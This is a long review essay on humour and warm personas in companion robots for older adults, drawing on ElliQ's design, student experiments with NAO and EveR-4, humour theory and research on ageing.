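# Humour and friendly personas in social robots for older people: design, evidence and risks

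## Background: companion robots, personas, humour and rapport

A social robot is a physical machine that interacts with people through speech, movement, expression or touch. Companies and university laboratories have built many for older people, chiefly those who live alone or in care homes. The robots keep them company, remind them to take medicine and prompt them to exercise. Some robots have a persona, a consistent character with a role, voice, manner and habits of speech, and several of these characters make jokes. Designers hope that people will like a warm and funny robot, talk to it often and act on its suggestions.

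In the spring of 2023, Jan Worrell, a widow in her eighties on the coast of Washington State, received ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot. In its first days she turned down its offers of a game and a joke. When it asked whether she wanted to talk, she answered, "With you?" The robot replied that it could talk the talk. "I just can't walk the walk," it went on. "They forgot to build my legs." Saslow (2026), in *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot*, reports that Worrell looked across at her late husband's empty chair and then agreed to talk, so it is unclear whether the joke persuaded her. Dor Skuler, a co-founder of the company behind ElliQ, thinks of the robot as a doting, optimistic teenage granddaughter with a gentle sense of humour, and he wants its owners to form deep, reciprocal relationships with it.

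### Types of robot

Many of the robots in this field cannot tell jokes because they do not speak. Paro is a robotic seal, Aibo is a robotic dog, and the Joy for All range consists of animatronic cats and dogs. Chi, Rébola and Malle (2026), in *What Does a Meow Mean?*, argue that speech would be unusual and perhaps disturbing in a robot cat, so they gave theirs meows, purrs and a collar that displays simple icons. They asked 315 people over 65 to describe in their own words what the cat was trying to communicate in nine situations. The median accuracy was 62 per cent with sounds and icons together, 70 per cent with icons alone and 41 per cent with sounds alone. But 88 per cent understood the cat's purring when it was stroked, even without an icon. These robots comfort people mainly through touch. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026)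 reports that Paro reduces loneliness in this way, but this evidence about companionship has little bearing on jokes.

Tabletop talking robots such as ElliQ have no limbs and hardly any face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, describes ElliQ as a small lamp with a swivelling head beside a touch screen. Unlike a smart speaker, which waits for a command, ElliQ starts conversations itself.

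Humanoids have a head, a body and usually arms. Pepper, NAO and the android Nadine appear often in research on care, where they mostly talk and gesture, but they are much rarer in private homes. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes humanoids as still far from useful in most homes, and as dangerous to a frail person if the robot trips and falls. The story's robot, Stretch, is a wheeled machine that older people in focus groups compared to a coat hanger. Many said they would prefer something like a pet. Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist who runs the Stretch trial, came to think looks did not matter.

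The South Korean company Hyodol makes soft dolls that speak like a grandchild, and it says about 14,500 are in use. According to Malay Mail's *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness* (2026), the doll greets its owner at the door, sings, gives meal reminders and asks for a pat on the head.

Few social robots have an abstract shape. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, a 2025 scoping review, identified 21 robots used in dementia studies, and only one had neither a human nor an animal form. Researchers also run experiments with embodied conversational agents, which are animated characters on a screen. These cost less than robots but have no physical body, so findings from them may not apply to a robot in the same room as the user.

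### From fixed scripts to language models

For most of the field's history, people wrote every line a companion robot spoke. The software detected a word, a touch or a time of day and played the matching line. The robot therefore told jokes exactly as written, but could do little with an unexpected answer. Hyodol's maker told Aju Daily in 2023 that its dolls could ask a question and make small talk, but could not understand what people said to them.

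Large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to generate replies, have removed much of that limit. Hyodol's doll now uses ChatGPT to converse, along with scripts that company head Kim Ji-hee based on interviews with older people. Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026), in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, find that developers usually add the model to an existing robot as a conversational module and leave the movement and control software largely unchanged. These robots can therefore talk far more freely than they can see or act.

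Companion robots are getting better at conversation. In a geriatric day-care unit, one team revised its robot over several rounds and added a language model during the process. Users' acceptability scores rose from 15.4 to 22.5 out of 30, and usability scores from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100, although the other revisions may account for part of the gain. A robot that ran on GPT-3.5, now several generations old, interrupted older adults in Sweden, repeated itself, replied slowly and gave out-of-date information. But Qiu and colleagues trace such breakdowns to speech recognition and speech output as well as to the model, and a badly timed pause probably harms a joke more than it harms a medication reminder.

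Free conversation has also changed developers' aims. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes Robin, a voice program for older people in an assisted living community. Its developers intend it to be a conversational partner that takes the initiative, so counting completed tasks would miss most of its purpose.

### How a joke works

Most philosophers and psychologists explain humour by incongruity, a mismatch between what someone expects and what they get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* sets out a version, due to the psychologists Jerry Suls and Thomas Schultz, in which the pleasure lies in resolving the mismatch. The listener notices that the punch line does not fit, then finds a reading under which it does. ElliQ's joke runs this way. To "walk the walk" normally means to live up to one's words. The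 mention of legs forces a literal reading, and a glance at the lamp on the table makes that reading true. A listener who does not know the idiom, or who mishears "legs", gets only an odd remark. (Other theorists think that resolution explains some humour and not all of it.)

James Beattie pointed out in 1779 that nobody laughs at an incongruity that arouses a stronger emotion, such as fear, pity or indignation. A robot's designer cannot control what state the listener is in, so the line about missing legs might charm one owner and hurt another who has just lost the use of their own. Schopenhauer added that people hate to be laughed at because it implies that their ideas do not match reality. A joke about forgotten pills would therefore touch a sore point for someone whose memory is failing. Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026), in *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, note from earlier research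 that humour can make a health setback easier to approach but can also lead people to take the message less seriously.

Psychologists sort how people use humour into four styles, which they measure with the 32-item Humor Styles Questionnaire. *The Dark Side of Humor* distinguishes the styles by whether the humour is benign or harmful and whether it serves the speaker or the speaker's relationships.

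| Style | Character | Serves | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliative | Benign | Relationships | Joking with friends |
| Self-enhancing | Benign | The speaker | Cheering oneself up when low |
| Aggressive | Injurious | The speaker | Teasing people to put them down |
| Self-defeating | Injurious | Relationships | Running oneself down to make others laugh |

The scheme describes people and fits robots imperfectly. Self-referential humour, in which a robot jokes about being a machine, resembles the self-defeating style but probably works as affiliative humour in practice. The self-defeating style is injurious in people because it harms the speaker, and a robot has no self-esteem to lose. Aggressive humour is still hurtful when it comes from a robot, because the target is a person.

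### Humour in later life

People over 60 told Aberystwyth psychologists that joking helped them cope with bereavement and health worries and gave them a social lifeline (Aberystwyth University, *Humour helps older adults navigate ageing*, 2026). In *What humour means to older people*, the lead researcher, Heap (2026), argues that older people mostly keep their sense of humour but find that the ways they can use and enjoy it have changed. Older people who live alone joke less, probably because they have fewer people to joke with, and public agencies tend to give robots to these same people.

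Jokes get harder to understand with age. Shammi and Stuss (2003), in *The effects of normal aging on humor appreciation*, found that elderly participants did worse than young ones at picking the right punch line and at a cartoon test, but reacted to humour with as much feeling. Mak and Carpenter (2007), in *Humor comprehension in older adults*, tested 41 older and 40 younger adults, and the older group again scored lower. Both pairs of researchers linked the difficulty to mental abilities such as cognitive flexibility, which a listener needs to drop one reading of a sentence and find another.

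The evidence on enjoyment is less consistent. In the review *Humor and Aging*, Greengross (2013) concluded that elderly people enjoy humour more than younger people do. Ng and Yow (2022), in *An Age-Related Positivity Effect in Humor*, showed four short comic videos to 56 Singaporeans, and the older viewers gave higher ratings. But Hevin, Gounden and colleagues (2026), in *Keep joking*, surveyed 101 French speakers and found that those aged 61 to 83 scored below the youngest group on both appreciating and producing humour.

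The difference in method may explain much of this. Hevin and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with statements about what makes them laugh, but did not show them any jokes. A person can enjoy a good joke while accurately reporting that jokes play a smaller part in their life than they once did. Reactions to actual jokes and videos are closer to how people would respond to a robot's humour, so the view that enjoyment stays largely intact still seems more likely. The evidence for that view comes from small samples and from comparisons between generations that grew up with different comedy. Hevin and colleagues also included only people with normal scores on a cognitive screening test, so their results do not extend to people with dementia.

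Older people seem to care less for humour at someone's expense. In *Age-related differences in judgments of inappropriate behavior*, Stanley, Lohani and Isaacowitz (2014) showed people clips of social blunders. Young and middle-aged viewers rated these as funnier than control clips, but older viewers did not. According to the University of Akron's *does your sense of humor change as you age*, the clips came from sitcoms such as *The Office*, and the older viewers preferred scenes in which several characters got through an awkward moment together. However, the meta-analysis *Does the Relation Between Humor Styles and Subjective Well-Being Vary Across Culture* cites research that found no age difference in how people use humour. Short, kind jokes are still a sensible default when a designer knows nothing else about an older listener.

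### Why people respond socially to machines

All of this research concerns humour between people. The usual reason for applying it to robots comes from *Computers Are Social Actors* (1994), in which Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber proposed that people apply social habits to computers. In one of their experiments, students completed a tutoring session on a desktop computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more highly than those who used a different one, as though they were being polite to it. Students in these experiments denied that they would treat a computer that way. Nass and Youngme Moon later called such behaviour mindless, meaning that a few social cues, such as a voice or a turn in a conversation, trigger a familiar habit before the person considers whether it is appropriate.

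Later work has narrowed the claim. Andrew Gambino, Jesse Fox and Rabindra Ratan argued in 2020 that people have lived with talking machines long enough to form habits for them that differ from those they use with one another. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2023, found no such effect with desktop computers, and suggested that the theory may hold only for technology that is still new. If she is right, people may respond socially to a home robot at first but less as the months pass, and a single laboratory session would overstate the effect. Age is a further complication because Nass's participants were students. According to *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, older adults often hold more negative implicit attitudes to robots than younger people do, though they are about as curious.

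### Liking, rapport, acceptance and attachment

People who respond socially to a robot may do so in several ways, and studies differ in which they measure. Liking is the opinion that the robot is pleasant or friendly. Rapport is a quality of the interaction, which Linda Tickle-Degnen and Robert Rosenthal analysed in 1990 as a mixture of mutual attention, good feeling and coordination between two people. Whatever a robot does in place of paying attention, researchers can observe only the person's side of the rapport, so they use questionnaires or record how much the person laughs and talks.

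Acceptance is a person's willingness to use a technology. The standard model predicts it from how useful and how easy to use the technology seems. *No Joke* (Li and Seaborn, 2024) drew on a version for older people that adds factors such as anxiety about technology and confidence in using it. Its acceptance questions, which asked older adults about an animated character, covered privacy and control as well as enjoyment. Attachment is a bond strong enough that losing it would cause distress. After a storm cut off Worrell's electricity and the robot ElliQ went dark and slumped forward, she told her friends that the sight had broken her heart.

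These outcomes do not always occur together. A visitor may enjoy a robot at a demonstration but not want it at home. Anthony Niemiec, who is 88 and has lived with ElliQ for about four years, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he sometimes has to order it to leave him alone, but he still uses it. Some older people in research at the University of Melbourne found companion robots patronising, while others welcomed the idea of having one. A joke that makes people like a robot more may therefore not make them more willing to keep it, and stronger attachment is not clearly a good outcome.

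The questionnaire researchers use most often, Godspeed, covers only part of this. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published it in 2009. It presents 24 pairs of opposed words, such as "unfriendly" and "friendly" or "machinelike" and "humanlike", and the respondent marks a point from one to five between the words in each pair. The answers give five scores, for how humanlike, lifelike, likeable and intelligent the robot seems and how safe the person feels near it.

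The questionnaire is short, which makes it easy to use and lets researchers compare robots. But Chin-Chang Ho and Karl MacDorman showed in 2010 that its scores for humanlike, lifelike and likeable are so closely correlated that they may partly reflect one general good impression. The pair "artificial" and "lifelike" appears on two of the scales. For the safety items, respondents rate how anxious or calm they feel, which can depend on much besides the robot. Researchers often hand out the questionnaire minutes after a first meeting, when the novelty is greatest. No item covers whether the robot was funny, whether the person would use it again or whether they would miss it.

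## How a humorous and warm persona is written

Intuition Robotics, the Israeli company that makes ElliQ, has a Character Design Team that writes and maintains the robot's persona. Its lead character designer, Jason Gilbert, has a background in storytelling, according to the Conversation Design Institute. The company has explained many of its choices in blog posts and interviews since 2017, but it has not published its internal guide to ElliQ's persona and character. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) discusses that guide, and two of its seven authors work for the company. These accounts are good evidence of what the designers meant to build, but much weaker evidence of how the robot behaves after months in someone's home or whether people enjoy it.

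Berlinger and colleagues separate ElliQ's friendly, encouraging and helpful manner from its moral limits, the things it would never say or do even if the user asked. ElliQ's owners cannot choose or rewrite its character, as users of some chatbots can, but the robot adjusts to them to some extent. In *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ's core strength, says Intuition Robotics*, Wessling (2025) reports that Skuler, the company's chief executive, compares this adjustment to how people show one side to friends in a bar and another to their parents.

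### Body, name and backstory

ElliQ's lamp-like head has no face, but it lights up when the robot talks. In *Intuition Robotics Tailors ElliQ to Help the Aged Overcome Isolation* (Demaitre, 2017), the designer Yves Béhar says that "the perfect robot shouldn't look like a Hollywood robot at all". Skuler later added that many people found fully humanoid robots a bit creepy.

Intuition Robotics' *Designing ElliQ, Part I* (2017) explains that the designers named the robot after Elli, the Norse goddess of old age who wrestles Thor, and added the "Q" to make the name sound like a machine's. Instead of eyes, the robot has a spot of soft light, which the designers call an "honest focal point".

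*Employing Socially Assistive Robots in Elderly Care (longer version)* (2023) instead proposes that NAO, a small humanoid, should present itself to lonely older people as a 12-year-old boy scout from Turin and try to become something like a grandson to them. This would give a writer plenty of warm material, but the robot would have to make up an answer whenever someone asked about its school or its parents. ElliQ can answer personal questions with facts about being a machine, and its writers turn these answers into jokes.

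Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, explain that the company also wanted the character to suit the culture of Americans born 65 to 100 years ago. In one of Skuler's early examples, the robot suggests listening to Frank Sinatra. Humour that relies on shared memories must also suit its audience, so a persona that works in Florida may need new jokes as well as a translation when it is used elsewhere.

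### Voice, movement and light

ElliQ has a woman's voice because of early tests with older adults. Skuler told Demaitre that women preferred it and men either preferred it or did not mind. The first synthetic voice was flat. The company did not consider this a problem in 2017, when its design post listed sounding like a machine among the robot's honest qualities.

The voice failed when people confided in the robot about an illness or a death. In Microsoft's *ElliQ by Intuition Robotics gains an extra layer of empathy* (2023), Gilbert says its monotone gave many users the impression that ElliQ didn't "care", which he calls quite possibly the worst outcome. The team switched to a ready-made Microsoft voice called Sara and overhauled the script tags that control pitch, volume and speaking style. They tried the new voice with about a dozen users for two weeks, then gave it to everyone. Gilbert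 reports that many users found the robot "happier" afterwards, but the source is a customer story published by the company that sells the voice, and it contains no measurements.

The robot's warmth was more at fault than its humour. Flat delivery works well for deadpan comedians, but few people want sympathy delivered that way. The same story includes a serious exchange, in which a user called Deanna told ElliQ that a good friend had died and it replied, "I wish I had arms so I could hug you." Like the joke about forgotten legs, the reply mentions limbs the robot lacks, but its purpose is to comfort. It also implies that the robot can wish for something, which is hard to reconcile with the company's statements that ElliQ cannot feel.

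Movement and light are also part of the writing. Intuition Robotics' *Designing with Expression in Mind* (2018) describes how the designers write a script, then sketch a storyboard around the sentence that ElliQ will speak. In 3D animation software, they place speech, other sounds, movement, light and the screen on a single timeline. They watch the result, refine it and store it online. In the home, the robot adjusts the performance to where the person is. Skuler says that ElliQ's gestures can look shy or embarrassed.

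Animating scripted lines in advance suits jokes, because an animator can decide exactly when the head turns or the light dims after a punch line. The animator cannot do that for a sentence a language model has yet to write, so generated jokes probably come with plainer gestures.

### Unprompted conversation and memory

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthony Niemiec's ElliQ greets him every morning, asks how he slept and then might suggest a workout. Skuler told Wessling that the robot starts about 60 per cent of its interactions. Its software combines many signals into a confidence score for whether this is the right moment. The robot may only switch on a light or flash something on the screen or, at its most intrusive, turn to the user and start talking.

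The software also has to choose what to say. Skuler told The Robot Report (2019) that small programs, each with its own goal, compete for the next turn, so the choice might be between a joke and a medication reminder. Other programs protect the user from embarrassment, and they delay the reminder if a friend is visiting.

ElliQ sometimes speaks at the wrong time. One owner told Fortune (2023) that she got frustrated when it interrupted her conversations with other people, which it did whenever it heard its name. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that some users were surprised or annoyed when the robot started conversations. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found such behaviour rude, intrusive or patronising. The paper also notes that nobody outside the company can tell how ElliQ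 learns from its users, because the software is proprietary.

Memory should help with some of this. ElliQ keeps a profile of what its owner has said and chosen, and refers back to it in later conversations. Skuler presents this mainly as a way to motivate people, with the robot bringing up the particular memory that will get someone to act on one of their goals. For humour, the more obvious uses of memory are to avoid telling the same joke twice and to return to one that went down well. Early testers wanted ElliQ to surprise them and not repeat itself, so the company had to write a huge amount of extra material.

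### Jokes about being a machine

If a user asks ElliQ about food, it replies that it only eats electricity and jokes about how grateful it is to be connected to power. Intuition Robotics' *Helping Seniors Cope with Loneliness* says that humour is the company's main way of reminding users that ElliQ is a device. The company's code of ethics also forbids the robot to pose as a human. ElliQ stops joking when the subject is serious. If someone confides that they are lonely, it acknowledges the feeling and suggests calling a loved one.

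The electricity joke suits its audience because it is short, needs no cultural knowledge and makes fun only of the robot. But a joke may be a poor way to remind users that the robot is a machine, because a robot that is grateful for its dinner sounds more like a person than one that states it runs on mains power. One user quoted in the same post was thrilled to have "somebody that is concerned with me".

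An experiment with young adults supports that doubt. In *Not Human, Funnier* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 32 people aged 19 to 31 watched two online stand-up acts by a language model. In one, the model joked about being an AI, with lines such as "I consume data the way you consume snacks." The other used generic comedy. The audience rated the AI jokes as funnier and the performer who told them as warmer, more humanlike and more lifelike, though not significantly more likeable. If older people react in the same way, ElliQ's jokes may make its owners think of it less as a device, even though it says in each joke that it is one.

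However, the generic act came from a two-sentence prompt, while the machine act came from detailed instructions based on the techniques of working comedians, so better joke-writing in general could explain much of the difference. The audience rated the machine comedian as less emotionally stable, which would be a drawback in a health companion, and some people tired of its complaints about being overused by humans. ElliQ's writers seem to have avoided that problem by having the robot express pleasure in its electricity.

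### Scripted and generated jokes

Some robots with scripted jokes still adapted to the audience. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025) describes how Heather Knight had a NAO perform human-written comedy, gauge the audience's reaction after each line and choose the next joke accordingly. Naomi Fitter's stand-up comedian, Jon the Robot, chooses its follow-up according to whether people laugh. Oregon State University describes a joke in which Jon complains that casting agents find it "too robotic". If people laugh, Jon asks them to tell the agents how funny the joke was; otherwise, it apologises for being caught in a loop and then gets stuck repeating a phrase.

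A script lets writers check every word and rehearse the timing. It also lets researchers give every participant the same material, as with the nurse robot EveR-4's three jokes. Scripted material eventually runs out, but a system that generates humour can keep producing new jokes and respond to what the person has just said. The quality of generated humour is less of an obstacle than it was. *A funny companion* (2025) cites studies in which people could not tell some AI-written jokes from human ones and came to appreciate AI humour more with exposure. It also cites a 2021 finding that people gave their lowest ratings to jokes they believed a machine had written. Prejudice may not fully explain those ratings, because people in that study tended to guess that a poor joke came from a machine.

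ElliQ uses both scripted and generated conversation. Wessling (2024), in *Intuition Robotics brings generative AI capabilities to ElliQ 3*, describes the Relationship Orchestration Engine, a program that selects from moment to moment whether the robot performs an action, follows a scripted conversation or uses a language model to generate speech. The Character Design Team keeps the persona consistent across all three by training and prompting the model and by writing scripts. According to the company, the team preserves ElliQ's "empathy, curiosity, and humor".

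Generated speech then has to get past three layers of protection, which Oitzman and Demaitre (2026), in *Negotiating independence*, set out:

1. The language models come with their makers' own safety filters.
2. A model built by Intuition Robotics intercepts medical advice and watches for sensitive subjects such as a mental health crisis. When necessary, it replaces the generated reply with a scripted one that lawyers have approved.
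3. A set of fixed rules keeps the robot kind and supportive, and makes sure that users still understand it is an AI.

So if an owner asks whether to double a dose, the second layer should stop the language model from improvising an answer. The company has not explained how it would catch a joke that hurts only a particular listener, such as a joke about stairs told to someone who fell last week. Developers can write explicit rules for humour, as Quan and colleagues did, and memory might help if the robot has stored a record of the fall.

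### A joking health interviewer

The prompts for ElliQ are secret. Medgyesy, Galas and colleagues (2025), in *Existential Crisis*, printed some of theirs, which makes their small system easier to examine. At the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam they programmed a NAO to ask ten questions from a health check, on matters such as allergies, broken bones, alcohol and exercise. The joking version worked like this:

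1. A prompt tells Llama 3, a language model from Meta, that it is Nao, a healthcare assistant who interviews new patients. The model writes an introduction and later puts each item on the health check into words.
2. NAO speaks the text aloud.
3. NAO's eyes turn from white to pink to show that it is listening, and a laptop records the answer. The team could not use the robot's own microphone because it was not good enough and picked up noise from the cooling system.
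4. The program measures how loud the recording is. Once the sound has stayed below a set level for 1.5 seconds, it decides that the person has finished.
5. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, turns the recording into text.
6. The text goes to Llama, which produces a witty remark about the answer, and NAO speaks it. The cycle then repeats with the next question.

The control version asked the same questions in a formal tone and made no remark on the answers.

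Twelve students talked to both versions, half starting with each. All twelve noticed the difference, and they preferred the joking robot by a large margin. On a five-point scale, average excitement was 4.0 for the joking version and 2.25 for the control, and average interest was 4.1 and 2.8. They also rated the joking robot as more humanlike, likeable and intelligent. Several said the control was like a form, and they gave it shorter answers.

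The humour also caused problems. One student reacted badly to being called a "potato", which the researchers attributed to cultural differences. Some felt the jokes were unsuitable for a medical setting. The model was too small to handle ambiguous answers, so it sometimes gave unrelated replies. The robot was also slow to produce witty remarks, which left some students confused or waiting in awkward silence.

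The students preferred the joking robot, but this preference is hard to interpret because the team made the control deliberately dull. They prompted the control to introduce itself, "be as monotone as possible" and ask its questions in a formal and direct tone, whereas they prompted the joking robot to be polite and pleasant. The joking robot also responded to what the students told it, while the control ignored their answers. Courtesy and attention might have produced most of the preference without any humour. To find out, the team would have needed a third robot that was just as pleasant and responsive but told no jokes.

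The most important prompt is also missing. The printed prompts for the joking version cover the introduction and the wording of the questions, and neither mentions humour. There must also have been an instruction to joke about the answers, but without seeing it, readers cannot tell whether the researchers asked for teasing or the model produced "potato" unprompted. A designer could fix requested teasing by rewriting the instruction, whereas unprompted teasing would require a filter or a better model. Other teams also cannot repeat the experiment with the same kind of humour.

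The questionnaire probably also biased the students towards the joking robot. They filled it in after meeting both versions, and the question about which they preferred used the labels "task-oriented" for one and "social and engaging" for the other. All of them were taking a course on social robots and had already worked with these machines. The researchers call the work a pilot, ran no significance tests and recommend trying the robot with older people. The study shows that a handful of students can enjoy a joking interviewer, but not how a patient of 80 would respond to one or whether the jokes lead people to give fuller or more accurate answers about their health.

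### Delay and comic timing

The awkward silences came from the robot's design. In ordinary conversation, people notice a gap of more than 0.7 seconds as long. NAO waited for 1.5 seconds of silence before treating an answer as finished, and only then began to transcribe it and compose a reply. A shorter wait would have made the jokes quicker, but the robot would have interrupted people who paused mid-sentence to find a word. Older people may pause like this more often than students, which would make it harder to choose the right wait for them.

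Delay can spoil the impression a character makes as well as its jokes. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people with an average age of 22 talk to virtual-reality characters that replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. The slowest characters seemed less competent and made a worse impression than the fastest, and 33 of the 54 people named one of the slowest as the character they liked least. Spoken fillers such as "Hmm, let's see", together with a thinking gesture, made the replies seem quicker but did not significantly improve the overall impression. A loading icon with a sound did not make the replies seem quicker or improve the impression. NAO's pink eyes showed students when to speak, which they found helpful, but gave no signal while the robot was composing a reply.

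Older people have raised the same problem. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes interviews with 17 people in London and 8 people with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka about a companion robot that ran on a language model. Their concerns included delay and turn-taking.

The pause after a joke also matters, and a robot can move on too quickly. Fitter's team tested this with Jon the Robot in front of audiences of 10 to 20. In one mode, the robot always waited five seconds after a joke. In the other, it waited for any laughter to die down before continuing. Labroots (2020) reports that audiences rated the jokes more highly when the robot adapted its timing to their laughter. Fitter writes in IEEE Spectrum that adapting the robot's lines to the audience did not make a full performance funnier, although it somewhat improved how people responded.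 Designers should therefore probably put at least as much effort into timing as into clever follow-ups. However, one person at home may only smile, and a robot that listens for laughter would miss that.

A robot can store scripted jokes and play them at once, but generated jokes are getting faster. Newer models take in and produce speech directly, without converting it to text and back, and Maslych and colleagues note that this can make the delay negligible when the connection is good. *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (2026) found that the size of the language model made little difference to what people thought of a robot in two-minute chats. It suggests that listeners may hear a small model's out-of-place reply as a joke. Relying on this is risky in a health interview, where an odd reply may mean that the robot has misunderstood an answer.

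### A medication reminder in three versions

In this invented example, a tabletop robot has to remind its owner, Ruth, to take a blood pressure tablet at nine in the morning.

| Version | The robot's words |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Good morning, Ruth. It's nine o'clock, time for your blood pressure tablet." |
| With a gentle joke | The plain reminder first. When Ruth says that she has taken the tablet: "Well done. I'd join you, but I only take electricity." |
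| With a joke that fails | "Ruth, you and my old memory card have a lot in common. At least they could replace mine! Did nine o'clock slip past you again?" |

The plain version gives the time and names the tablet. It works for Ruth every day, whatever her mood, and she can act on it even if she hears only the last few words.

The gentle version leaves that reminder unchanged and puts the joke after it. By then Ruth has dealt with the tablet, so the joke cannot distract her from it or make it seem less important. The robot makes fun of itself. The joke depends on one word, "take", which Ruth has just heard in its ordinary sense, so she has little to remember. Missing the joke does her no harm. The writer can script the line in advance so that the robot says it without a delay. The robot should then pause briefly in case she laughs or answers. It should use the line only on occasional mornings,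 because if Ruth heard it daily she would know it by heart by the fourth day.

The third version replaces the reminder with a joke and never mentions the tablet. To work out what the reminder is for, Ruth has to connect a memory card with her own memory and then guess why nine o'clock matters. Jokes that need this sort of mental switching tend to get harder to follow with age. The joke is also at Ruth's expense, and its subject, her memory, may already worry her. The word "again" makes it an accusation. The line about the replaced card mocks the robot a little, but only to point out that Ruth is worse off.

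On some mornings the robot should use the plain version whatever its persona. If the dose has changed, Ruth needs to hear only the new instruction. If she feels dizzy or asks about side effects, a joke would suggest that the robot had not taken in what she said. If she can't remember whether she has already had the tablet, a light remark might encourage her to take a second one, so the robot should tell her not to guess and offer to call whoever helps with her medicines. If she has a visitor, it should wait for a private moment before mentioning the tablet.

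## Experiments with students and other younger adults

Much of the research on joking robots has used university students, who are easy to recruit. A 2019 experiment at the University of Auckland is the most informative of these studies because the two versions of its robot differed in little except the jokes.

### A nurse robot with three jokes

The Auckland robot, EveR-4, has a woman's head and neck, soft silicone skin and no body. *Amusing Androids* (Johanson, Lim and colleagues, 2020) reported how 91 students and staff reacted to it as a nurse in a mock clinic, where it spoke only scripted lines. The participants' average age was 25, and 73 were women.

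Each person talked to the robot twice, for about five minutes each time, reading their own side of the conversation from a script. In the first conversation they asked about the medical practice, as if deciding whether to join it, and then rated the robot. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a joking or a neutral version for the second conversation, in which everyone asked about influenza and how to book a vaccination. Both versions gave the same information, but the joking one added three humorous remarks. In one it said, "I caught a computer virus once and it was terrible", and blamed a flash drive from a strange computer. Everyone then rated the robot again.

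People who heard the jokes rated the robot as more likeable, more lifelike ("animacy" on the Godspeed questionnaire), more empathetic and more sociable, and they felt safer with it. They were also much more likely to laugh. The jokes made no significant difference to how intelligent or humanlike the robot seemed. The researchers had expected both to rise, according to the trial's public registry entry, ANZCTR's *The Healthcare Robot Study* (2019).

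Jokes therefore made the nurse seem better company, but not cleverer. They may also have made it seem less serious. Slides by Johanson, Ahn and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Interactions with Healthcare Robots*, list the words that people chose more often for the joking robot. Most are flattering, such as "warm", "happy" and "imaginative", but one is "frivolous", which could be a disadvantage when a nurse is giving medical advice.

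### How large the effects were

Johanson and colleagues reported each result as an F value, which compares the difference between the groups with the variation within them. The results are easier to interpret as *d*, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average.

For two groups of equal size, *d* is about 2 × √(F/89), where 89 is the number of participants minus two. For likability, F was 7.74, which gives a *d* of about 0.6.

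| Rating | F | p | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability | 40.27 | below 0.001 | 1.3 |
| Likability | 7.74 | 0.007 | 0.6 |
| Empathy | 5.60 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| Animacy | 5.24 | 0.024 | 0.5 |
| Perceived safety | 5.19 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Intelligence | 0.60 | 0.441 | 0.2 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.00 | 0.989 | 0.0 |

With a *d* of 0.6, a randomly chosen person who had heard the jokes would give a higher likability rating than a randomly chosen person from the neutral group about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the jokes had no effect. For sociability, the figure would be about 83 per cent. The jokes therefore had a moderate effect on liking, and the two groups' likability ratings still overlapped considerably.

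These figures are rough. With 91 people, the true effect on likability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0. The researchers also adjusted for each person's first rating, which removes some of the variation between people and so makes *d* larger. If the first and second ratings correlated at 0.7, the likability effect would be closer to 0.4 in unadjusted standard deviations. The sociability figure is the least certain, because people answered the personality scale by choosing between opposed words, and the researchers do not explain how they scored those choices.

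The p values show how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. The threshold is usually 0.05, but the registry entry names six main outcomes, and a strict correction for testing all six lowers it to about 0.008. The likability result still meets that threshold, but the results for empathy, animacy and perceived safety don't. The animacy result is further weakened by a note in the 2021 slides that mentions lower scores at the first meeting. The null results are also uncertain, because the trial was too small to rule out an effect on perceived intelligence nearly as large as the one it found on likability.

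### What one short meeting can establish

The main strength of this experiment is random assignment. Before the second conversation, the two groups could have differed only by chance, so the jokes, or something that came with them, caused the higher ratings. But the joking robot also made three more remarks than the neutral one, and its line about the virus was a confession as well as a joke. Like the test of the NAO health interviewer, the experiment did not include an equally talkative robot that made no jokes.

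The experiment cannot show how patients would respond, because the 91 participants were healthy volunteers acting out a scene at a university. The Medical Republic's *Make 'em laugh* reported that bad jokes from a robot "can help put patients at ease" and wrongly described the participants as meeting EveR-4 while they got their annual flu vaccination. Nobody was vaccinated. Someone waiting for a test result has more on their mind than a student reading from a script. The researchers also did not test whether people remembered the advice or later booked a real appointment, so the trial offers no evidence that jokes make people follow a robot's suggestions.

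It also shows little about older people. When Li and Seaborn tested an animated character on 249 older adults, its humour had no significant effect on acceptance. Nor does it show how people respond to a robot's humour over long periods. The Auckland team added the first conversation to reduce the novelty of meeting a robot, but five minutes is a short time to get used to one, and a person who lives with a robot may hear it joke every day for years.

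The team recommended repeating the trial with patients in a natural setting. The newer experiments described below used different robots, tasks and kinds of joke, so none of them is a direct replication.

### Confessions, smiles and sympathy

The Auckland group had come across humour by accident. In an earlier trial, Johanson, Ahn and colleagues (2019, *The Effect of Robot Attentional Behaviors on User Perceptions and Behaviors*) had 181 people, average age 26, check in with a NAO acting as a medical receptionist, in conversations of about three minutes. For one group, the robot admitted to being a little nervous and, when people said, as scripted, that they had forgotten their doctor's name, replied that it sometimes forgot things too.

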